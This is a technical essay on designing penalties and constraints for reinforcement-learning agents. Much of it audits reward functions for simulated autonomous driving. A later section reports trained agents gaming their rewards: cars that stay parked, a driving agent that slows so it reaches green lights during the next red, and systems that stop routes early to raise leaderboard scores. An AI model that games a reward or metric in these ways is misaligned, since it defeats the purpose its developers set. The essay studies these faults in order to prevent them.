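Sometimes even the safest useful action carries some risk. A penalty then lowers the agent's expected reward for ordinary, permitted behaviour as well as for forbidden behaviour.

Suppose a car trip is worth 100 points and careful driving carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. Tailgating gains 1 point but raises the risk to three in a million. Because the added risk is two in a million, a crash penalty above 500,000 points stops the tailgating. Above 100 million, the car stops making trips at all, because the expected penalty for careful driving exceeds the value of the trip. Any penalty between these two values prevents tailgating without preventing trips. But suppose another forbidden manoeuvre also gains 1 point and adds a risk of only five in a billion. Stopping it takes a penalty above 200 million, which also stops the trips,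 so no crash penalty will make the car both take the trip and obey this rule.

For such risks, the penalty sets how much danger the agent will accept for a given gain in task performance, and the expert has to choose that amount. A very large penalty produces the policy that *ROSARL* calls safe, which accepts any loss of task reward for the slightest reduction in risk. That may suit a robot crossing a room, since it has to finish somewhere. It would be a bad way to treat low blood pressure, where the dose that minimises the chance of a fall below 60 might harm the patient in other ways. The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* does not cover such risks. The paper expects the result to extend to systems with disturbances if the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance. Where it can't, the paper recommends a limit on the risk instead, and expects that penalising failures would make the agent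 perform worse than it could within such a limit.

### Budgets that no fixed weight can meet

A limit on risk, or on the average number of violations, causes another problem. For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a noisy short cut past a school, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or the long way round, with a reward and cost of 0. The city allows an average cost of up to 0.3 per trip. If the robot takes the short cut with probability θ, its average reward and average cost are both θ, so the best policy within the limit is to take the short cut on 30% of trips.

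If the budget is replaced with a penalty of w each time the robot takes the short cut, the robot's average penalised reward is θ(1 − w). The best policy takes the short cut every time if w is 0.99 and never takes it if w is 1.01. At exactly 1, every value of θ scores zero, so 30% is no better than 100%. More careful tuning cannot help, because no weight makes the 30/70 mixture better than the alternatives.

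*Safe Value Functions* contains an example with the same structure and explains it by a general fact about decision problems. When an agent maximises a single reward, at least one best policy involves no randomness, but the best policy under a budget often has to choose randomly between actions. A fixed penalty weight can therefore make such a policy optimal only if it makes those actions equally good. This problem does not arise when the expert's rule is "never", because a budget of zero requires no randomness.

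The example is extreme because it has only one kind of trip. Suppose instead that the short cut saves a whole number of minutes from one to ten, with each saving equally common. With a penalty worth 7.5 minutes, the robot takes the short cut when it saves eight, nine or ten minutes, which is 30% of trips. A fixed penalty still could not match a budget of 35% exactly, but it could come within five percentage points. So in a varied environment a fixed penalty may come close to the budget, provided the developer finds the right one and the mix of trips does not change afterwards.

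Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no penalty weight comes close to working. A robot patrols three places, here called the base, the gate and the yard. From the base it must move to the gate or the yard, and from either of those it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at the gate and at least a third in the yard, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. One solution is for the robot to toss a coin at each step to choose between its two available moves, which gives each place exactly a third of the time.

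A single reward for this task would give the robot 1 point per step at the base, and weights λ₁ and λ₂ per step at the gate and in the yard. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the base as often as it can, which is every other step. It then spends only half its time at the gate and in the yard, when the task requires two thirds. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot stays for ever at the gate or in the yard, whichever has that weight. If both weights are 1, every step earns the same reward, so all policies tie.

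This result is consistent with a well-known theorem that, for constrained problems of this kind, the right weights give the right optimal value. Once the required amounts are subtracted, the weights of 1 and 1 give the correct value, a third. But they give it for every policy, good or bad, so the robot can't use them to work out how to achieve the best score.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose including the weights in the state and continually adjusting them while the robot works. If the robot has spent too little time at the gate, λ₁ rises until it goes there and stays for a while. No single setting of the weights produces an acceptable patrol, but switching between settings does, on average over time. In a larger simulation, where the robot had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements. The weights record how far the robot has fallen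 behind on each requirement, so its behavior can no longer be described by one fixed rule for each physical position.

A penalty can also meet a budget exactly if it applies to the *average* cost and not to each step. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes an existing algorithm, P3O, that applies no penalty while the expected cost is within budget and penalises any excess at a fixed rate. For the delivery robot, the objective becomes θ − κ × max(0, θ − 0.3). With any rate κ above 1, the best choice is exactly 0.3. If the penalty grew with the square of the excess, the robot would always go slightly over, to 0.35 at κ = 10 and 0.305 at κ = 100. A finite rate therefore works only if the penalty has a sharp corner at the budget. A reward for a single step can't do this, because whether today's short cut should be penalised depends on how often the robot takes the short cut overall.

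### Why not choose an enormous number?

In the deterministic case, a larger penalty never makes the best policy worse. But an agent has to find that policy from limited experience, which the theorems don't address, so a very large penalty may still be a poor choice. *Safe Value Functions* recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough.

One problem is noise. Training changes the policy in the direction of the gradient, which the agent estimates from recent episodes. Suppose breaking a rule gains 1 point, the risk of harm is one in 100,000, and the developer sets the penalty at 200,000, twice the threshold. Breaking the rule then loses 1 point on average, but 99,999 attempts out of 100,000 gain a point and the remaining one loses 199,999. The agent would need about 1.6 million attempts to estimate the average to within half a point. Until then, the agent estimates that breaking the rule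 is profitable or, just after an accident, catastrophic. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that large penalty weights can increase the variance of the gradient and lead to over-cautious behaviour.

Errors in the agent's value estimates also matter more when the penalty is large. Most agents estimate values with a neural network, which tends to give similar states similar values. With a threshold of 15,100, a safe state worth 60 may lie next to an irrecoverable one worth thousands of points less. An error of 1% on the penalty is 151 points, more than the agent could earn by doing its task perfectly for ever. The network can therefore give safe states near the boundary very low values, and the agent may avoid a safe route. *Safe Value Functions* says that its analysis breaks down for such networks, because values on the two sides of the boundary are no longer independent. It leaves open whether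 some finite penalty still guarantees safety.

The agent may also stop exploring. Early in training it has little skill, so whatever it tries near a hazard is likely to go wrong. If each mistake brings a large penalty, the agent can learn to keep away before it discovers that a careful approach would have worked. Thomas and colleagues tried several fixed values of C and found that larger ones led to substantially fewer violations in training but slower progress on the task. In the lava grid world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5. Agents trained with small penalties ended up in the lava, while those with large penalties took longer to train. Reduced exploration is probably part of the reason the reward of the humanoid robot described earlier collapsed under a much larger penalty.

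Penalties of a sensible size can still perform well. In a simulated navigation task, the self-adjusting penalty from *ROSARL* led to far fewer collisions than two constrained training methods with a budget of zero, although the agent also earned less reward. The researchers had changed the task so that any collision ended the episode, the case their theory covers, so the comparison may favor their method.

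### Which rules have an exact penalty

| Rule | Is there an exact penalty? | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Limits an action that the agent fully controls | Yes | The most that one violation can gain |
| Forbids an outcome in a deterministic system | Yes, if unavoidable harm always arrives within a fixed time | The range of rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay |
| Forbids an outcome that depends on chance, where the agent can always avoid it completely | Yes, if every unsafe choice carries at least some minimum risk | The same, plus that minimum risk |
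| Forbids an outcome that no action can rule out | No | How much risk the expert would accept for how much gain |
| Allows a budget of violations above zero | Usually not as a fixed charge per step | The budget, and a way to measure the average cost during training |

The entries in the middle column assume an agent that finds the best policy and does not choose at random. The developer can use an upper limit on the gain and the delay, and a lower limit on the risk, instead of precise figures. But each limit has to hold in the worst state the agent could reach. A developer who has only watched typical episodes will tend to underestimate the gain and the delay and overestimate the risk, and all three errors make the penalty too small.

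In the first row, a program that can recognise and penalise a forbidden action could mask it instead, and then nobody has to estimate how much reward the action might gain.

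## Auditing a penalty before training: the case of driving

A car in traffic can't eliminate the risk of a crash, so the crash penalty sets how much risk the agent will accept to make a trip. Developers often discover this level of risk by training an agent and watching it drive, but they can calculate it beforehand from the reward function and a few assumptions about a typical trip. Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed eight checks of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023) and tried them on published driving research. Two are short calculations.

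### Parked or crashed

Outside an emergency, anyone would prefer a trip in which the car stays parked to one in which it drives perfectly until it is halfway to its destination and then crashes. The first trip should therefore have the higher return.

CIRL, a driving agent that Liang and colleagues published in 2018, shows how a penalty that looks large can fail this test. The agent lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle and another 100 for every time step in the oncoming lane. Ten times a second, it also earned points equal to its speed in km/h. At 60 km/h it earned 600 points a second, so the collision penalty offset the reward from a sixth of a second of driving. For a 1 km trip, Knox and colleagues calculate a return of 36,000 if the car arrives, 16,900 if it spends a second in the oncoming lane and crashes halfway, and 0 if it stays parked.

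A reward that fails the test will not necessarily make the agent crash on purpose. Under CIRL's reward, a crash halfway also forfeits the 18,000 points the agent would have earned on the rest of the trip, which deters it much more than the penalty does. But the reward encourages the wrong choice when the agent cannot drive safely, for example because a sensor has failed. A car that is sure to crash halfway should stay parked, but under this reward the best policy is to set off.

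The calculation leaves out discounting because Knox and colleagues treat the reward as a description of the task and the discount factor as an aid to training. Including discounting would not improve the result for CIRL, which used a discount factor of 0.9 per step. At that rate, when the car sets off, a crash 30 seconds later has practically no weight.

### Kilometres per crash

Comparing two certain outcomes catches only the worst mistakes. The next check brings in probability. Suppose a successful 1 km trip has a return of 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway has a return of −90, and staying parked has a return of 0. If the car arrives with probability p, driving and parking are equally good when

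10p − 90(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.9. The indifference point is therefore a 10% risk of a crash. At that risk the car completes nine trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds another half kilometre, so it drives 9.5 km per crash. In general,

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

The developer can now compare the reward with human drivers. Knox and colleagues took crash rates by age from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which counts crashes reported to the police. They multiplied the risk by 37 for a drunk driver, using an estimate from earlier research. Their figures imply roughly one crash per 75,000 km for a sober American aged 16 or 17, and one per 2,000 km for a drunk driver of the same age.

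Running the calculation backwards gives the penalty needed for a human-level crash rate. At 75,000 km per crash, the car completes 74,999.5 trips for each crash and earns 10 points on each trip. To cancel those points, the crashed trip's return must be about −750,000, more than 8,000 times the −90 in the example. Even for the drunk teenager's crash rate, the return must be about −20,000.

These figures depend on the length of the trip. If the 10 points are for a 10 km trip, the figure for the sober teenager's crash rate is only −75,000. A developer who copies a reward from a project with trips of a different length therefore also changes its safety standard. Each figure is the total for a crashed trip, including points earned before the crash, so if the car earned 5 points on the way, the penalty must be 5 points larger. Those 5 points hardly matter here, but in CIRL the points earned on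 the way caused the whole problem.

Even with a crash return of −750,000, a manoeuvre that gains 1 point increases the expected return if it raises the risk of a crash by less than about 1.3 in a million.

### What the audit found

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from specialist driving venues. They examined ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, because only the CIRL paper fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. A crash was impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine rewards to test.

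Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashed trip a higher return than the parked car. The two that passed were a 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections, which breaks even at one crash per 110 metres, and LeTS-Drive, which Cai and colleagues published in 2019 for driving through crowds. LeTS-Drive, the strictest, had a crash penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so a crash at the car's average speed of 1.35 m/s lost about 2,326 points. With the small penalties for time and acceleration, a crashed trip returned about −2,342, a successful one −31 and two minutes of standing still −120. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but only −2,342 fits its formula and its result.) Driving therefore breaks even with standing still at p = 0.9617, which on trips of 40 metres is 1.02 km per crash.

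Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would still get a higher reward for driving than for staying parked.

The factor of 2,000 is rough, because Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, and police reports leave out minor bumps that a simulator would count. But only a very large error in the assumptions would close a gap that size. One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and most of the others were for agents that drove only in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody.

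The full list of checks is below. Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the others as a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| Preference order | Two trips that people and the reward rank differently | Parked and crashed |
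| Risk tolerance | An indifference point far from what people accept | One crash per kilometre |
| Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns a trained agent more reward | Driving in circles to collect points for progress |
| Missing attributes | A result that matters but has no term | Harsh braking loses nothing if no term covers comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same result | A crash penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
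| Trial-and-error design | A reward that developers adjusted until the agent drove well | All eight teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No stated time step, discount factor or ending condition | Nine of the ten papers examined closely |

The loophole check mostly requires a trained agent, and the trial-and-error check requires the history of the design. The other checks require only the written reward and some knowledge of the task.

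Knox and colleagues allow exceptions to the first check when the designer can justify them, and an expert's rule is a good justification. The advice to penalise driving too close as well as crashing is therefore compatible with the check, even though keeping a distance is a way of driving. If the law requires a safe distance, keeping it is part of the task. A term added only to speed up learning lacks this justification, and 13 of the 19 papers had at least one term that Knox and colleagues confidently classed as shaping. One racing agent earned less for driving away from the middle of the track, and its developers reported that it missed the best racing line as a result.

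### Would a large enough penalty just teach the car to park?

Researchers can reasonably defend a small crash penalty, because a large one can stop an agent from exploring early in training. If an agent crashes once every 10 km and each crash brings a return of −750,000, it gets a far higher return by staying parked. In *DriveMind* (2025), comparison agents that received only penalties almost stopped moving, and one whose crash penalty dominated its other rewards was often too cautious.

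Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning, unlike the acceptable risk on the road, depends on how well the agent already drives. A developer can therefore start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. In the example, an agent that crashes once per 100 km still gains by driving as long as the crash return is above −995. When the agent crashes only once per 1,000 km, the developer can lower the return to nearly −10,000. They also suggest starting from a policy that drives fairly well.

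They did not test this schedule, and it does not remove the noise that a rare but enormous penalty adds to training, so the developer would probably also need to penalise following too closely. But the reply answers the original defence, because a small penalty is the wrong standard for deciding whether the finished agent is safe, even if it is right for a beginner.

### Why watching the agent is not enough

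Most developers choose their weights by training an agent, watching what it does, changing the reward and training again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to design a reward for a very small task.

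The agent in this task moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 point for each step when the agent wasn't hungry would have worked.

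Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the food and water. This happened mainly because they scored each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up what the agent could collect over time. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 points a step, even though "neither" had the highest score and "both" the lowest. CIRL's collision penalty has the same weakness, because 100 points seems large on its own but not beside the total points for speed.

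Trial and error also fits a reward to the training set-up in which the developer tested it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). Of the 22 participants included in this comparison, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard training method.

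The percentages come from one toy task with no safety rule, so they are weak evidence about driving. If anything, a driving reward gives its designer more chances to make mistakes. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn. The developer of a driving agent could tune the second version freely and still judge the finished agent by the first, in which a crash has a return of −750,000.

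### The car that will not wait

The same kind of calculation applies to a car that has already set off. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but an agent that loses points for every moment without progress may drive into the obstacle, because a long wait can lose more points than a crash. The example is an illustration, not an experimental result.

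Isele and colleagues' intersection reward shows when this would happen. The agent lost 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a crash, so without discounting, a wait of more than 200 seconds is worse than crashing at once. Their episodes lasted at most a minute, so the case never came up. With their discount factor of 0.99 it wouldn't have come up anyway, because even an endless wait loses only 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point. In general, crashing beats waiting for ever when

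loss per step / (1 − γ) > crash penalty.

A developer should therefore do the calculation both without discounting, to check whether the reward describes the task properly, and with discounting, to see what the agent is likely to learn.

Abouelazm and colleagues redesigned the reward to avoid the problem. They dropped the penalty for running out of time, made the crash penalty rise with speed from 25 to 50 points, and added a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles and obstacles. In simulated intersections, adding the proximity penalty to an otherwise similar reward cut the share of trips that ended in a collision from 35.5% to 19.6% in the lightest traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the densest. But the cars also left the road more often, on 7.3% of trips in light traffic, up from 0.2%.

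However, their reward still has a term for driving at a desired speed, which deducts 0.125 points per step from a stationary car under the published weights. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever would lose 12.5 points, less than any crash. With 0.999, it would lose 125 points, more than the worst crash, and the original problem would return.

### Driving rewards since the audit

In their 2024 review of driving rewards, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most papers still just added the reward terms together, and that papers that weighted the terms often set the weights by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered about 100 papers that used the CARLA driving simulator. More than 80% of them relied on methods that learn without a model of what will happen next. Such an agent cannot foresee a crash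 it has never experienced, so it depends heavily on the reward.

Some newer designs fix particular faults. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision replaces the car's entire return for a 3.2-second stretch with −5, so progress just before the crash can't make up for it. *CRAFT* (2026) penalizes a collision once, at the first impact, and more heavily at high speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) draws each simulated driver's crash penalty weight at random between 0 and 1 and includes it in the agent's observations, which produces a mix of cautious and reckless drivers. At 10 m/s, the most cautious drivers lose 2 points in a crash, as much as they earn from eight waypoints, while the least cautious lose almost nothing.

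Two other recent rewards would do badly in the 2021 audit. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal earns 1 point, a collision loses 0.75, and the car can carry on afterwards. A car that hits another vehicle once and still arrives scores 0.25, while one that never moves scores 0. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes away 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Leaving aside its smaller terms for speed and progress, three successful trips offset five such collisions. As its title indicates, the paper does not rely on the reward alone for safety, which is probably better handled by separate risk control. Two designs can't show how common each fault still is.

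Developers may soon be able to automate part of the audit. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward's ranking of trips matches a domain expert's, which extends the parked-or-crashed test to many pairs of trips. The score covers only the trips that someone thought to include. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues objected similarly that the loophole check is impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They suggested using software that generates dangerous traffic situations to look for cases a designer would miss.

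## How trained agents escape a penalty without obeying the rule

An audit on paper finds only the loopholes that someone thinks to look for. People discover others after training, when the agent incurs few penalties but clearly isn't doing what the expert wanted. Researchers call it *reward gaming* when an agent collects reward or avoids penalties in a way that defeats the rule's purpose.

An agent can also behave badly because it got stuck partway through learning. This looks similar but needs a different remedy. To tell the two apart, a developer can calculate the return that a competent driver would get under the same reward. If the misbehaving agent's return is higher, the reward is at fault, and more training will probably make the behaviour worse. If the competent driver's return is higher, the agent has missed a better policy, and the training may be at fault.

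### Standing still

When a reward consists only of penalties, the highest possible return is zero, and a car can get it by staying parked. *DriveMind* includes two such agents in its comparison, whose only reward in the CARLA driving simulator was a penalty for collisions. They averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered 5 and 15 metres per episode, and never completed a trip successfully.

Their safety figures were good. Their average collision speeds were 0.24 and 0.10 km/h, compared with 2.07 km/h for an agent that drove at 21 km/h. The lowest collision speed in the comparison, 0.003 km/h, came from an agent that drove at 0.20 km/h and never succeeded either, and the researchers mark that figure as the best result. Without the progress figures, a reader can mistake a car that barely moves for one that drives carefully. Computing compliance only over at-risk states helps, because a car that has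 moved five metres has been in very few of them.

*DriveMind*'s own agent shows how easily this fault can arise by accident. Part of its reward multiplies a score for speed by scores for lane position, heading and stability, so a zero on any of them makes the whole product zero. When the researchers removed this part, the agent's speed fell from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h. *DriveMind* calls this part a critical safety veto, but the result suggests that it was also the agent's main incentive to move.

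The training set-up can hide a flaw in the reward. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. The agent still learned to drive, partly because it was also learning to imitate human drivers, and partly because the other cars were replaying recorded trips and would hit it if it stood still. Without the imitation, and in traffic that reacts to the agent, the best policy under that reward is to park.

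The usual remedy is to reward progress, but a progress term alone may not be enough. One agent in the *DriveMind* comparison earned reward for progress and overtaking as well as safety, yet averaged only 1.25 km/h.

### Waiting at a green light

Roach, a well-known driving agent from 2021, had ample incentive to move. Its reward was a sum of terms for matching a desired speed, position and direction, which a rule-based planner calculated at every step. At a red light the desired speed was zero, so a stopped car earned the full speed reward while the light stayed red.

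In CARLA, lights are red for a long time and green for a short time. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, they found that after about two million time steps the car sometimes waited at a green light. It lost a little speed reward while the light was green, then collected the full speed reward during the next red, with no risk of a collision. In many training runs, the car later stopped doing this. But in an example from a fully trained agent, the car still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 once it had passed. The researchers presume that it slowed down to arrive during the next red.

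The car broke no traffic rule by doing this. It earned reward at every step for *obeying* a rule, so it gained more the longer it stayed where the rule applied. The reward function should penalize the car for running a red light and add nothing when it stops.

Jaeger and colleagues then compared this reward with a simpler one of their own at different batch sizes. The batch size is the number of time steps that the training method averages over for each policy update. Larger batches let developers spread training over many simulators and so use far more data. The results below are driving scores, averaged over five training runs. The driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, reduced for each infraction.

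| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (terms added) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (terms multiplied) | 21 | 38 |

The collapse from 34 to 2 happened because, with the larger batch, the car failed to drive at all on many routes, not because it waited at green lights. A stationary car in the right place, facing the right way, scores well on position and direction and loses only part of the speed reward. A competent driver would have earned more, so this agent was stuck rather than gaming the reward. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

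The researchers suggest that small batches make updates noisy, and that the noise helps an agent escape such a trap. A simpler reason may be that the agent trained with larger batches had too few rounds of updates to escape. The researchers enlarged the batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round, so if the total amount of driving stayed the same, the agent went through only a quarter as many rounds. However, the agent with the CaRL reward trained under the same conditions and improved.

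### Multiplying instead of adding

CaRL's reward at each time step is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a minor rule and falls towards 0 when the car breaks that rule. The factor for speeding drops steadily from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lane sets the corresponding factor to 0. If the car is forecast to hit something within the next second, a factor of 0.5 applies for the following 50 seconds.

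Major infractions end the episode. These include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, taking a wrong turn and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty T is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 otherwise. The car's main loss is the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. Ending the episode therefore deters an agent only if it would otherwise have gone on to earn reward, which is not true of every robot.

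A stationary car earns nothing under this formula, however well it is positioned, because the formula multiplies all the other terms by the car's progress, which is zero. Each route also offers only 100 points in total, so a car cannot collect unlimited reward by waiting.

Multiplication also makes choosing weights somewhat easier. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the car drives at 51. Its progress per second rises by 2%, but the speeding factor falls by 12.5%, so its total reward falls. The same is true of driving 1 km/h over any limit above 8 km/h. Doubling the reward for progress wouldn't change this, because the penalty is a share of the car's reward. With a fixed penalty, the developer would have to recalculate the penalty after such a change.

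One drawback is that a factor can't fall below zero, so a car 30 km/h over the limit loses no more than one 8 km/h over. Factors for rules that an untrained agent can't help breaking, such as those on comfort, must also stay above zero, or the agent would never receive a reward to learn from.

The CaRL agent, trained for 300 million time steps with a batch size of 16,384 and a wider view of the road, reached a driving score of 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22 on the same routes, but it trained on a thirtieth of the data, so the reward does not account for the whole gap. The CaRL agent hit 0.36 vehicles and 0.01 pedestrians per kilometre, compared with 2.42 and 0.45 for Roach. These routes are full of staged emergencies, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Still, the CaRL agent hit a vehicle about every three kilometres, so it had not learned to treat avoiding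 collisions as a hard constraint.

The formula helps explain why. A car that crashes halfway along its route scores 50 − 1 = 49, while one that stays parked scores 0, so this reward fails the same test as most of the driving rewards in the 2021 audit. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that an agent early in training would not lose reward by setting off.

Discounting weakens the deterrent further. At ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than about half a minute away hardly count. For a car at CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h on a 1 km training route, all future progress is worth about 4.6 points, so a crash loses about 5.6 points including T. Saving a second gains about 0.46 points, so the agent comes out ahead on average if the risk of crashing is below about 8%. The near-miss factor probably does more to keep the car safe, because triggering it loses about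 2.3 points even if the car doesn't crash.

The same reward produced a different fault on nuPlan, a simulator that runs recorded traffic scenes for exactly 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early could not gain or lose any more reward, so agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. The researchers added a bonus for every moment without a major infraction, worth up to 60 of the 100 points. A parked car now gets 60 and a car that crashes halfway gets about 50, so the reward passes the parked-or-crashed test. The bonus also brings back a reward for standing still, but this is less of a danger on nuPlan because each car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver.

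A reward that adds up several terms can still work. On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues added terms for speed, comfort and near misses to the progress term and doubled the training data, which together raised their agent's score by about 2.5 points. In early tests in CARLA, though, a reward of this kind again produced cars that didn't drive. The team also cites Gigaflow, which trained on a sum of terms and scored slightly higher than their best nuPlan agent, 93.8 to 93.1, but used about a thousand times as much data. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) adapted Gigaflow's method, adding up terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and so on, and giving each simulated driver its own random weights.

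On these CARLA routes, CaRL scored higher than the other learned planners Jaeger and colleagues tested, but the rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) later trained a planner to copy PDM-Lite. Their planner scored 74.7, although it hit slightly more pedestrians than CaRL (0.03 per kilometre).

### Stopping before the end

Jaeger and colleagues also wanted the best policy under their reward to be the best under CARLA's driving score. This holds for a perfect driver, but the driving score itself had a loophole for imperfect ones.

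CARLA's public leaderboard ranks driving systems by driving score. In version 2.0, this was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a fixed number for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A system that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route would score 10 × 0.6 = 6 points if it stopped after the first kilometre, but only 100 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 points if it finished.

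| Distance before stopping | Version 2.0 score | Version 2.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 km | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under version 2.0, this system should stop after two kilometres. In general, if infractions multiply the score by I for every kilometre, a car that completes a fraction x of a route of L kilometres scores

100 · x · I^(xL).

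The first part grows in proportion to distance while the second shrinks exponentially, so the curve rises, peaks and falls. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at x = −1/(L ln I), or −1/ln I kilometres into the route. This distance doesn't depend on the route's length, so a system should stop after the same number of kilometres on a 10 km route as on a 100 km one. If vehicle collisions are its only infractions, stopping early raises its score whenever it expects more than about two collisions on the whole route.

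In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) estimated I at 0.43 for their own entry and the average route length at 10.3 km, which puts the peak at 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km. Because both numbers were estimates, they set the car to stop after 1.5 km. On CARLA's validation routes, this raised its driving score from 0.96 to 5.10 without improving its driving, while the share of the route it completed fell from 68.5% to 11.5%.

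People found this loophole and programmed the car to use it. The system had been trained by imitation, without using the score. But a reinforcement learning agent that received the driving score as its reward would have the same incentive to stop, and could learn to do so without being programmed to. Zimmerlin and colleagues also noticed that none of the good entries on the leaderboard had completed more than 18.1% of the test routes. They concluded that all of these entries stopped early, deliberately or not. Some of the cars may have got stuck.

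A developer who tested only on short routes would probably have missed the problem. *Bench2Drive*, a popular set of CARLA tests, has routes of about 150 metres. Few systems average two collisions in that distance, so nearly all of them do best by driving on.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying the completed share of the route by the factor for a single kilometre instead of the factor for the whole drive. The score then rises in proportion to distance. They also used harsher penalties to keep scores low, and on this measure their full drive scored 4.9 and the early stop about 2.

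CARLA changed its own rule in March 2025. Its announcement said that entrants were no longer trying to complete the route but to find the best moment to stop. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new factor as

1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …),

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is its weight, for example 1.0 for a pedestrian and 0.7 for a vehicle. The announcement calls the new rule linear, which it isn't, but it does work for a system that commits infractions at a steady rate. As the last column of the table shows, such a system always gains by continuing, although the gain gets smaller.

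The new rule is also flawed, because it penalizes further collisions only lightly once a system has driven badly. Under the old rule, every vehicle collision removed 40% of the remaining score. Under the new one, the first removes 41% and the tenth only about 9%.

The new rule also doesn't remove every reason to stop. A car that has driven nine clean kilometres out of ten has 90 points. If it is sure to hit a vehicle in the last kilometre, finishing would leave it with 59. In this case the car should stop, because stopping avoids the crash.

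Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) reject earlier test results for two leading systems because they say the old formula is flawed. In their own test under the new rule, without early stopping, a system from the same family as Zimmerlin's completed 39% of the validation routes and scored 4.4. They had to use those routes because CARLA's official test server was inactive.

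### Moving the violation to where nothing measures it

A penalty can also reduce the violation it measures while another becomes more common, which is harder to notice than a parked car or an abandoned route. In the intersection experiments described earlier, a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles reduced collisions, but the cars left the road more often, which the developers noticed because they were counting both.

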